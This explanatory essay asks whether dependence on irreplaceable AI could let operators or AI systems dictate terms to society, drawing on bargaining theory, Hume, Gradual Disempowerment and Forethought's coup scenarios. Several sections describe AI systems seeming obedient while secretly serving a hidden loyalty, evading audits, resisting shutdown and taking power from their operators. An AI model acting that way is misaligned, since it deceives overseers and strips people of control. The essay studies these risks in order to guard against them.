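# Whether AI systems that are too capable to replace could let their operators or themselves dictate terms to humanity

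## When dependence on a service gives someone power over its users

A recurring claim in AI governance is that AI systems could become too useful to give up, and that this would let either their operators or the systems themselves dictate terms to everyone else. An operator is the person, company or government that decides what an AI system does and who may use it. Some philosophers hold that people would have a master in either case, however well the master treated them. Critics think this dependence is much like others, and that competition and law can keep it in check.

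People also worry about dependence on AI for other reasons. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warned that people who hand over many of their tasks to AI assistants could come to rely on them in unhealthy ways. But reliance alone doesn't give anyone power. Farmers rely on rain, for example, but nobody can withhold it. Reliance gives someone power only if they can withhold what others rely on and live with the consequences.

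The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) equates the power of one party, A, over another, B, with B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can supply, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the expense and trouble of switching. A home builder, for example, depends more on a loan agency if no other agency will lend. Emerson defined power as the resistance from B that A could overcome, so A may hold power over B for years without making a demand. The agency also needs borrowers, so it has an advantage only to the extent that the builder needs it more than it needs the builder.

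### Why an electricity company does not govern its city

A city cannot replace its electricity grid within months. Hospitals, water pumps and telephones stop working without it, and few households own a generator. Yet the mayor does not take orders from the company that runs the grid, and residents owe it little beyond the monthly bill. Several things keep the company from using the city's dependence to demand almost anything it wants, and a highly capable AI system might weaken all of them.

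The company's staff can refuse to black out a city to force a change in the law. The plan would need control-room engineers, line workers and managers willing to pass the order down. They live in the city, or their relatives do, and they can strike, stall or call a newspaper. An AI operator might need far fewer people, because shutting a user out of an online service takes only a change to an access list. If AI systems also do the maintenance, the security and the accounts, few employees remain whose refusal would matter.

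The power company also depends on its customers' payments. Its power lines into a city have no other use, and it still owes wages and debt payments during a blackout, so cutting off supply starts to hurt it at once. An AI operator that stopped serving the public could use the same machines to design products, trade or do research for itself. In *The AI curse*, the legal scholar Stephen Holmes writes, "Where there is no need, there is no leverage." He adds that this would matter even if AI didn't make ordinary people useless, as long as it made the powerful less dependent on them.

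For now, AI operators still depend on other people. Holmes points out that data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, require land, water, electricity and local permission, so an operator is itself a customer of the electricity company and depends on the community around the site. He doubts that this protection is secure, because a government committed to the industry could take the land by eminent domain (compulsory purchase for public use), override local planning powers with federal law, or invoke emergency authority over the grid. If operators no longer needed local permission, residents could not bargain by withholding it.

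Law is another restraint. In many countries a public regulator limits what the company may charge for using the network and obliges it to connect anyone who pays. Legal penalties give the company a reason not to cut users off, though it still could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes how such penalties can reduce one person's power over another even inside a household. This restraint is harder to apply to AI. A regulator can count kilowatt-hours and inspect pylons, but the cost and quality of an AI service are harder for an outsider to judge and change from one version to the next. The more serious difficulty is that the enforcer may also use the service. A finance ministry that collects taxes through an AI system, or an army that plans its supplies with one, has to consider what would happen to it if the operator responded to a fine by stopping work.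 If the operator is a government, the restraint depends on whether courts and a legislature can still bind it.

If regulation fails, the state can take the company over. Britain and France both nationalised their electricity supply in the 1940s. The new owner replaces the directors but keeps the engineers, so the supply continues. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and a state that obtained the file and enough suitable chips could in principle run it with fewer workers than a power company employs. But an operator can erase the file or send it abroad, which it could not do with a power station. And if AI systems have taken over the engineering, there may be no engineers for the state to keep, and it would have to rely on the seized system to run itself for its new owner.

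According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that only agents, meaning beings able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, can dominate people, though some philosophers disagree. On this view, storms and diseases harm people without dominating them. The same is true of an electricity grid, which can fail but has no aims and so cannot demand better terms from its users. AI systems that make plans and carry them out are harder to classify. If one came to pursue goals of its own, it might be able to bargain with the people who depend on it.

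If one of these restraints fails, the others can still hold. A fully automated electricity company would have no staff to refuse orders, but it would still go bankrupt without customers and still answer to the regulator. The claim about AI therefore requires several restraints to fail in the same period. Its defenders can reply that the failures have a common cause, because AI that does the work of employees, taxpayers and civil servants weakens the first three restraints together and leaves the state less able to manage a takeover.

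### What "irreplaceable" can mean

People who call an AI system irreplaceable may mean either of two things. Supplier irreplaceability means no other provider could deliver the same AI service in time. Technology irreplaceability means the work can no longer be done without AI, whoever provides it.

Dependence on AI and dependence on a particular company can each occur without the other. Suppose that five companies sell equally good AI accountants and that human bookkeeping has died out. Clients cannot do without AI, but they can switch companies within a week, so a company that tried to dictate terms alone would lose its customers. All five acting together could succeed, and so could the systems themselves, if they stopped work at the same moment. Now suppose that one company has an AI accountant far better than any other, but every firm still employs bookkeepers who can do the job. The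 company can charge a good deal for its lead, but it cannot ruin anyone by leaving.

Whether users can replace a service in time depends on how long they can manage without it. A tax office might manage for a year while it trains staff or moves to a rival system, but an intensive care ward may have only minutes. The same service can therefore be replaceable for one user and not for another. Similarly, a country that needs five years to rebuild a service cannot replace it during a dispute that lasts a month.

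The remedies also differ. Rival suppliers and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them, make a single supplier easier to replace. Neither helps a society that has forgotten how to work without AI. That society needs trained people, paper procedures and working older machines, which cost money every year and look wasteful until something goes wrong.

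### Who sets the terms, and by what means

An operator sets the terms when people decide what to demand and the AI system is the thing they threaten to withhold. The system in this case does as its operator instructs, and its obedience is what makes the threat credible. A system sets the terms when it determines for itself whether to go on working and on what conditions, and the operator cannot make it do otherwise. The second case requires much more: aims that differ from the operator's, some means of resisting shutdown or replacement, and, if the system is to outlast a quarrel with people, a way of keeping its machines running without them. (The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI that could maintain and multiply itself after all humans had died self-sufficient.)

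The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses warehouse and delivery workers under automated managers, which assign the workload and penalise slow workers by cutting their paid hours or dismissing them. The workers usually have no way to contest a decision. The company is the operator and sets the terms, because it chose the software and can switch it off, though the workers may feel that the software is in charge. It would be harder to tell who sets the terms if an operator had the legal right to switch a system off but did not dare to because too much would stop.

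Leverage differs from coercion, whoever sets the terms. Leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more if cooperation ended, and every seller of something scarce has some. Coercion is getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that people stretch the word in everyday speech to cover advertising, peer pressure and the need to earn a living. Most philosophers who have written on coercion use the word more narrowly, for the sort of power that states and armed robbers have.

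The definition is hard to apply to a service because it is unclear what "worse off" should be measured against. The philosopher Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that, by this test, a merchant who raises his prices would be threatening his customers, when he is only making them a poorer offer. A university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes this exchange. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adds a helpful condition, that the person making the threat must lack an independent right to impose the loss. Its example is a firm that controls an online gateway to job openings and threatens to shut out applicants unless they provide private information.

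On that reading, an AI operator's demand to "accept these terms or we stop" can be a threat to a hospital whose contract guarantees the service, but is probably just a bad offer to a shop with a month-to-month subscription. The distinction gets harder to draw as dependence deepens, because a service that everybody has used for ten years has become the normal course of events, whatever the contract allows. London and Heidari observe that relying on an AI system for something vital makes the stakes high even where they were low before, since any fault in the system then affects the user's freedom or health.

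A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used or threatened. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker can speak only because the employer allows it. An AI operator would likewise dominate its users if nothing stopped it from raising prices or refusing customers, even if it had never done either. Domination thus differs from leverage, which concerns what one side can get, and from coercion, which concerns what it does to get it.

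### A bargaining example

A calculation shows the combined effect of a worse fallback for users and greater independence for the operator. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Users' position before the AI service existed, when they relied on older methods, counts as zero. The service is worth V = 100 to them. If they and the operator fail to agree, users get their fallback, worth u, and the operator gets s by using its capacity for something else. Running the service costs nothing extra.

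If they do agree, there is 100 to share. Neither side will accept less than it could have without a deal, so u and s come off the top, and the deal creates a gain of V − u − s. Suppose the two sides split that gain equally. The operator then receives

p = s + (V − u − s)/2 = (V − u + s)/2,

and users keep V − p. The payment p need not be money. It could be data, votes, exemption from a law, or obedience.

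| Situation | u | s | Gain from a deal | Operator gets | Users end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival service is nearly as good | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| No rival; older methods still work | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| As above, and the operator can use its capacity itself | 0 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Older methods lost, so stopping is ruinous | −100 | 40 | 160 | 120 | −20 |

In the second row, users lose the rival supplier, and the operator's share rises from 20 to 50. In the third row, users' need and the service are unchanged, but they pay 20 more because the operator now has another use for its machines. In the last row, users have also lost the older methods, so refusing would leave them at −100. They therefore pay 120 for a service that is still worth 100 to them, which leaves them at −20, worse off than if they had never adopted it.

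A falling u represents irreplaceability. The drop from 60 to 0 is supplier irreplaceability, and the drop from 0 to −100 adds technology irreplaceability. A rising s represents the operator's independence from the people it serves. Lowering u by one point or raising s by one point moves half a point from users to the operator. But as long as the older methods survive and u stays at zero, no value of s can leave users below zero, because they would walk away instead. Users can end up worse off than if they had never adopted the technology only if they lose that fallback. With s at 40, this happens once u falls below −60.

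Users can reach the last row through steps that each look sensible. Early users are in the first row and come out 80 ahead. A firm that lets its own bookkeepers go saves their wages and can still hire other firms' bookkeepers in an emergency. Once enough firms have done the same, there are no bookkeepers left to hire and every firm has lost its fallback, though no single firm's decision did much to cause this.

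Independence from users strengthens an operator's demands only up to a point. When s exceeds V − u, no deal is worth making. If u is 0, an operator that could earn 110 by using its capacity in other ways would stop serving the public, and users would return to the older methods. If u is −100, the operator can gain from a deal until s reaches 200. Anyone who dictates terms to people must want something from them. An AI system with no use for human labour or money might still want people to leave its machines alone, and that would be enough for a bargain. If it wanted nothing from people, they would be in danger of being neglected or removed as an obstacle, rather than ruled.

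The electricity grid shows how much this arithmetic leaves out. A city without electricity is surely in the ruinous case, so we can set u at −100, and its electricity company has little other use for its lines, so we can set s at 0. The formula then gives the company 100, the entire value of the service, but ordinary cities pay far less than that.

Law is part of the explanation, since a regulator that caps the payment at 30 overrides whatever the parties would have agreed. Force is another part. A state that can seize the machines leaves the operator far worse off without a deal than s suggests. An operator that can attack its users' networks could likewise threaten something worse than stopping the service, which lowers u further. Rival suppliers enter the formula only through u, and an equal split probably understates their effect, since two sellers of the same service can undercut each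 other until little profit is left. The equal split is itself an assumption, and a side that can wait longer or hides how badly it needs a deal will usually get more than half.

The example also treats users as one bargainer, when there may be a hundred million of them. If one user leaves, the operator can sell the freed capacity to the next person in the queue. Each user alone therefore faces an operator with a high s, even if the operator would have nothing should the whole public refuse together. Emerson listed four ways a weaker party can restore the balance. It can want the good less, find another source, or make itself more valuable to the stronger party, often by granting it status. It can also join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn, and Emerson's example of this is organised labour.

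Against an AI operator, the first two ways are keeping older methods in use and encouraging rivals, which both protect the users' fallback. Joining together works by lowering s, so it stops working once the operator can use its capacity without customers. Making oneself more valuable fails when the stronger party wants nothing people can offer. A human operator still lives among other people and may want their approval, so this last method can work on a human in ways it might not work on an AI system.

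## The view that operators could rule without the public's cooperation

Rulers have usually needed people to carry weapons, collect taxes and keep ports and offices running, and those people could refuse. Several writers on AI believe that this dependence has limited rulers at least as much as any constitution has. They argue that if AI systems could do the same work, an operator could rule a country without needing many of its people to cooperate.

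### Why rulers have needed cooperation

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern so many. He reasoned that the governed always have more force on their side, so their rulers must depend on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government benefits them or has a right to rule. He thought this was true even of despots, since a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals but still had to win over his own guards.

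The American political scientist Gene Sharp later made the same idea the basis of a theory of nonviolent resistance. If a ruler's power consists of other people's obedience, those people can take it away by refusing to obey, for instance through strikes, boycotts and mass resignations. Some refusals matter much more than others. A dictator can withstand a shopkeepers' strike for months but may lose power within a day if the palace guard refuses an order. An operator could therefore escape the most dangerous refusals without automating a whole economy.

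In an essay published in August 2026, Holmes uses this dependence to explain why democratic rights have lasted. He argues that workers, women, soldiers and dissidents won their rights by making it dangerous to exclude them, and kept them because the powerful still needed ordinary people. States that fought with mass armies needed recruits and taxes, and people who fight and pay for a state will eventually ask for a say in it. Holmes also argues that Henry Ford paid his workers five dollars a day because mass production needed customers who earned wages.

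Another of his examples doesn't quite fit his conclusion that leverage comes from what people can withhold. Rich city dwellers paid for sewers and clean water because disease spread to them from the poor, who were withholding nothing. So people can matter to the powerful because of the harm they might cause, as well as the work they might stop doing. An operator who wanted to ignore the public would need both substitutes for workers and protection from rioters and rebels.

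Holmes thinks the older forms of dependence have already weakened, since professionals, contractors and drones now do more of the fighting. He also rejects the idea that companies will always need ordinary people as customers, because an automated economy could sell abroad, to the government, or to households living on credit and public payments. People on a stipend might buy plenty, but they would have no labour to withhold and would pay little tax. Their rights would "become favors, held at the pleasure of those who grant them." They would be in the position of Pettit's worker, who can speak freely only because the employer allows it.

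### What a state gets from its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go through the things that a state gets from its citizens and ask what would happen if AI supplied them. They start with taxes. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. If AI systems did most of the work, the government could collect its revenue from the companies that ran them, and it would have less reason to care whether citizens were productive or content. (Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are the usual comparison.)

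States also get their soldiers, police and spies from the population, which restrains governments in two ways. A government cannot treat the families and neighbours of its troops too badly, because the troops might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance could help a government predict protests and break them up before they had any effect, which would reduce the threat of revolt, the public's last resort.

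Law depends on people too, because officials and judges use discretion when they apply it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take a growing part in drafting legislation, interpreting it and perhaps deciding cases. Fewer people would then be able to soften a harsh rule, and the rules could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to tell them what they were allowed to do.

This could happen without anyone wanting it. A state that keeps human analysts and officers may fall behind one that replaces them with AI. A finance minister may want tax returns processed faster. Leaders may also like AI officials that take no bribes, build no factions and raise no objections of conscience. The early results could be good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected would increasingly ask AI systems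 which laws to pass and how to write them. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state treats human decisions as a source of error and removes people from decision-making altogether.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them, so the payments would give it leverage over them.

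Their chapter supports only half of the claim that operators could dictate terms. It explains how the public could lose its ability to refuse, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone else gaining that power. Ministers in such a state might be as unable as voters to change its course. For an operator to rule, someone would also have to be in command of the systems.

### How a small group could take power

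The most detailed account of how that could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far more advanced than anything then available but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

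A coup today needs soldiers who will go along with it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Forethought identifies three developments that could remove this protection: AI workforces that obey a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

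If an AI workforce is loyal to one leader, that leader is most likely a head of state or a military commander. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy AI-controlled robots in place of soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

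A leader who replaces soldiers with obedient AI systems no longer has to worry that they will refuse his orders. If he also puts such systems in the ministries, he removes the civil servants who might have stalled an order or told a journalist about it. Their removal matters most in bodies whose job is to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission. After a coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The leader could even replace the people who had helped him take power, who in an ordinary dictatorship would be his most likely rivals.

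AI systems might refuse such orders. Forethought doesn't expect them to obey leaders blindly by default, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has tried to train its models to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. In the blogger Doug Belshaw's paraphrase, Claude should resist helping anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

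The comparison with a soldier holds only in part. If a commander gives an illegal order to a thousand soldiers, each of them might refuse independently, but a thousand copies of one model will mostly give the same answer. That would be an excellent safeguard if the copies reliably refused, but one persuasive wording could win over all of them at once. The developer can also train another model that doesn't refuse. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* (2026) criticises the constitution for dwelling on the dangers of centralised power and all but dismissing those of decentralisation, including states too weak to act.

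An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. The head of an AI company is the most likely to try this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could too. Forethought describes how a chief executive could spread such a loyalty. He first replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually an army buys the company's systems, which pass its security tests and wait for his signal.

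Engineers would be the first to lose the power to refuse. In 2025, building a hidden loyalty into a leading model took a great deal of technical work, and the people doing it would have known. If AI systems did the work instead, the chief executive might be the only human who knew. The army's generals and procurement officers would still have the right to reject the model, but they couldn't reject it over a hidden loyalty they were unable to find.

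Forethought concedes that detection methods will also improve, and that finding a hidden loyalty may be no harder in principle than creating one. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and less access to the model and its training data. This problem is worse when the supplier cannot be replaced. A government that can buy equally good systems from several developers can use one to examine another. If a single company is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones capable of the examination, and they may have the same hidden loyalty.

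**Exclusive access.** The operator could be a company head, a head of state or a few senior officials. This route depends on a few people having access to much stronger AI systems than everyone else, and unlike the other two routes, it doesn't require an army or civil service to have adopted AI. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Fearing misuse, the company might withhold its strongest systems from the public and most of its staff. Its chief executive could still demand unrestricted use of them, perhaps arguing that it would make him more productive.

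Such a group might hack the military's autonomous weapons and turn them on the government, or build its own weapons. In another scenario, a company has replaced all its employees and built a large base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that attack military and political leaders. A private army on this scale would once have needed thousands of scientists, builders and factory workers, any of whom could have quit or alerted the authorities, but this company no longer employs any.

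The force need not match a national army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. Partial automation could therefore be enough, which makes Forethought's argument stronger than it would be if a ruler had to replace every soldier.

These routes can also combine. Forethought imagines a US government project led by a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On the advice of an AI that nobody else can use, he has a hidden loyalty built into every later system, including those the military deploys. When the president moves towards war, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. Several things have to go wrong at once for this to happen: the project needs a large lead over everyone else, Reeves has to escape supervision while he dismisses his staff, and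 the military has to deploy weapons it cannot properly inspect. Forethought thinks a crisis could lead to the last of these, because a military that fears a war may deploy weapons hastily.

Reeves takes control of the government's AI systems and uses force, rather than threatening to switch them off unless it obeys. None of the other operators gets their way by threatening to stop a service either. Dependence on AI helps Reeves, since a military that had kept human soldiers could have ordered them to resist, but it matters more that he no longer needs anyone's help. The argument about coups is therefore mainly about an operator's independence from other people, and it would still partly hold if every customer of the AI company could switch to a competitor.

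### Taking power and drifting into it

A general strike or a mutiny can stop a coup because a coup depends on orders that people can refuse, such as an order to fire on a crowd. The losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe involve no such order. Nobody is in a position to refuse a ten-year fall in the share of public revenue that comes from wages.

Hadshar's article *Extreme power concentration*, last updated in December 2025, describes how a deliberate seizure of power could combine with economic forces and "epistemic interference". The economic forces include workers' loss of bargaining power and the possibility that one company or country grows richer than the rest of the world combined. Epistemic interference means anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and acting on it together. It could be deliberate, as in a propaganda campaign, or a by-product of events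 moving too fast for people to follow.

In her main scenario, AI companies gain power over the US government without a coup. In 2029 an invented company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, but drops the idea when the council's economic models predict economic collapse. Those models run on Apex technology and are subtly biased towards the company. By 2035 Apex and its partner could seize the council outright, but their executives have no reason to do so.

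The operators in this story are company executives who want power, but they get it from a frightened government, a useful product and a public that wants to beat China, all of which would exist without them. The president can still legally refuse the merger, but he no longer has a way to judge whether he should, because his advisers all rely on systems built by the company he is trying to restrain.

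In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar said that she didn't expect a country such as the United States to abolish the vote. She imagined instead that parties would use biased AI systems to choose candidates, who would then compete to offer the most generous handouts. Voters would be growing richer and might not object. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believed. This slow loss of public leverage can make it easier to seize power later. Once nobody had a job to strike from and the army consisted of machines, a government that cancelled an election might suffer no economic harm.

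Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most of today's rich and powerful, so there is good reason to expect resistance. Hadshar thinks resistance might fail because events could move faster than institutions can respond and people might not recognise what was happening until late. People might also be distracted by other concerns, such as losing their incomes or arguing over whether AI systems deserve rights. She adds that the companies and countries leading in AI already seem to be seeking power for themselves, even though each encourages the others to race.

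Hadshar and Davidson both helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, but Hadshar gives more weight to economic change and public confusion. Even so, when Qureshi asked her in a December 2025 interview whether deliberate schemes were more worrying than impersonal forces, she said that if she had to choose, she would say they were. She also thought we should probably expect powerful people to be actively pursuing such schemes. The distinction matters because inspectors who look for hidden loyalties may catch an executive plotting to seize power, but this method won't detect a problem if a government has simply stopped needing its taxpayers.

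### What could still hold an operator back

Other companies and governments will have powerful AI too, and could use it to expose or resist anyone attempting a takeover. Forethought agrees that widely shared capabilities would make a coup much harder, but doubts that they will stay widely shared. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. The first developer whose AI systems can do AI research might widen its lead over the others, and a government might merge the competing projects for security.

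AI hardware already comes from very few companies. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, but each has good reason to stop the other two from taking over. These figures are better evidence that a cartel or a government could control the supply than that one developer will have no rivals. Hadshar acknowledges that automated research might speed up progress only modestly, which would give lagging developers time to catch up.

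Rivalry between operators protects the operators more than the public. A president with an army of obedient robots needs an advantage over his own citizens, and it makes little difference to them that a company abroad has equally good AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls this kind of advantage asymmetric, because AI adds to something one side already has, such as a security service. Several operators could also keep one another in check while ignoring everyone else. Hadshar counts this outcome, in which a fairly broad set of organisations holds power and elections no longer decide much, among the milder possibilities.

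A ruler might still need people to accept his right to rule, and Hume thought this acceptance mattered a great deal. He observed that a class could own much of a country's property for ages without governing it, because people were attached to their old constitution and would not support a newcomer who claimed authority. On that view, AI companies could become immensely rich and still have to obey elected governments. But Hume thought a class that already had some constitutional share of power, however small, could easily expand that share to match its wealth, and he gave the House of Commons as an example. AI companies have no seats in a legislature, but they lobby legislators, and governments may come to rely on their advice.

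Qureshi raised a modern version of the point in the interview. Pensioners and unemployed people can vote in wealthy democracies, so political rights evidently don't depend on each person's usefulness. Hadshar agreed that beliefs about who deserves a say matter, but she didn't want to rely on them. Most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and AI systems that supply much of what people read could change what they believe. Another difficulty is that today's pensioners live among workers who can strike and who expect to grow old, whereas a country where nobody worked would have no such group to defend the rest.

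Hume argued that rulers depend on opinion because the governed have the greater force. That argument is weaker once machines do the fighting. An emperor guarded by robots does not need to persuade human guards to obey him. He might need to be believed only for a few days, while human officers were still deciding whether to resist. Forethought describes plotters who break into an AI system that advises the whole officer corps and use it to tell every officer that the coup has already succeeded.

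Hardware is a firmer obstacle for now, since AI still needs chips, power stations and people to build and repair them. Holmes cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who strongly opposed it. If AI replaces office workers before it replaces electricians and builders, manual workers might even gain bargaining power for a while. Hadshar sees this as an opportunity for people to secure better institutions before their stronger position fades. They would have to see the need in time, however, and workers whose wages are rising sharply may not feel that the public is losing its leverage.

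An operator who relied on AI for everything might also lose power to the AI. Hadshar points out that fear of this could deter people from attempting a takeover. Forethought likewise thinks that few would attempt a coup with AI systems that were obviously pursuing their own aims. But a coup that relied on systems that only appeared obedient might succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves.

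Fear of betrayal by the AI system restrains only an operator who suspects it, and it doesn't protect the public, who would have lost their say whether the operator or the system ended up in control. The risk of betrayal does weaken the claim that an operator could rule securely without anyone's cooperation. An emperor who distrusted one guard could ask another to arrest him, but an operator who has replaced the soldiers, officials and engineers with copies of one AI system has nobody else to ask.

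## The view that the systems themselves could set the terms

In principle, an operator who distrusts an AI system can still switch it off. Some writers doubt that this option would be of much use once a society depended on AI, because switching the system off could do more damage than anything the system seemed likely to do. People would then keep accepting its decisions even if they disliked them. Other writers fear that AI systems will develop aims of their own and use people's dependence on them to achieve those aims.

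### Dependence without a threat

The best-known version of the drift argument reached a wide readership through Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil named only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and one gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter.

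Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and asked what would happen if the machines made their own decisions. He expected people to hand over more and more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results, without any voluntary surrender or seizure of power. Society would meanwhile grow more complicated, until nobody was intelligent enough to make the decisions that kept it running. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide." If people kept control instead, he expected a tiny elite to hold it and no longer need anyone else's work.

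Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on the quotation, although Joy's main worry was technology that could copy itself destructively. The passage is still discussed because it describes a loss of control without a malicious machine or an obviously foolish decision. Readers can assess its reasoning without accepting Kaczynski's other beliefs.

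Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seems to have found this comforting. But Kaczynski's argument also depends on gradual change, because people would notice a sudden loss of control over their machines and would probably object.

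A quarter of a century later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave the drift an economic cause. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will lose to competitors that allow it. In their account, AI systems that began by writing emails go on to run projects, departments and supply chains. Managers who try to keep supervising them find that business now moves too fast for people to follow and that only more AI can keep up.

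Hendrycks and his co-authors call the next stage "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking a collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take charge again. Shutting the systems down becomes more and more harmful. Armies are in a similar position, because a force that gave up AI would be no match for one that kept it. After a long series of decisions that each saved time or money, people have only a marginal role in their own economy, and AI systems have effective control.

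Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with electricity grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But engineers change how a grid runs every day, and they can replace its power stations one at a time without cutting off the supply. The harm of stopping everything would give control to AI only if people also could not correct it or replace it piece by piece. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that delegation alone does not amount to a permanent loss of human power. People may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For the loss to be permanent, entanglement would have to destroy these too, which Hendrycks and colleagues assert but do not show.

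Kaczynski's point about complexity could fill part of this gap. If nobody understands why a system distributes food and fuel as it does, nobody can tell which part of it to change. But people can judge the results of a decision without understanding the decision itself, just as airline passengers who can't fly a plane can tell when it has landed in the wrong city. Complexity is a greater obstacle when the results take decades to appear, or when people can learn about them only from the same AI systems.

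A country may depend on an AI system too heavily to shut it down, while its enemies could do so with little harm to themselves. Much of *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns how states could sabotage one another's AI projects, for instance by hacking a training run or attacking a data centre. The victim's dependence would do little to discourage such an attack, because the saboteur would not suffer the effects of the shutdown. This is a poor safeguard, but it means that AI could be beyond the control of the people who rely on it and still be vulnerable to others.

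Nobody makes a demand in this scenario. On the standard philosophical view, only agents can dominate people, so a society that depends on machines without aims is not dominated. But it has lost the option of doing without them, much as a town below sea level has lost the option of letting its dykes decay.

### How dependence raises the price of stopping

An invented example shows how dependence can reverse a decision while the danger stays the same. Suppose that running an AI system carries a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs a society ten years' output. The expected loss from running it for another year is

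0.01 × 10 = 0.10,

or 10 per cent of a year's output. At first, firms still have their older methods in working order, and a year without the system costs 2 per cent of output. Stopping is then clearly worthwhile. Twenty years later the older methods have gone and a year without the system costs 20 per cent. Stopping now costs twice as much as it saves, so a government that weighs the figures carefully will keep the system running.

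| | Cost of stopping for a year | Expected loss from continuing for a year | Cheaper choice | Yearly accident risk above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods still work | 2% | 10% | Stop | 0.2% |
| Older methods lost | 20% | 10% | Continue | 2% |

The last column is the cost of stopping divided by the ten years' output that an accident would destroy. Dependence has made a careful government willing to accept ten times the risk. If experts' estimates of the danger ranged from 0.5 to 4 per cent a year, any of them would justify stopping at the lower cost, but at the higher cost the government would have to decide which experts to believe.

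Looking at one year at a time also hides how the risk builds up. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one accident that destroys a decade's output is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. The society runs this risk even if each yearly decision to continue is correct on that year's figures.

Giving up AI permanently could be a better deal than stopping for one year. Suppose the society could rebuild its older methods at a one-time cost of half a year's output, after which doing without AI would again cost 2 per cent of output a year. It would save 8 per cent a year and recover the one-time cost in a little over six years. But a government facing an election in four years might leave the rebuilding to its successor, which would have the same reason to wait.

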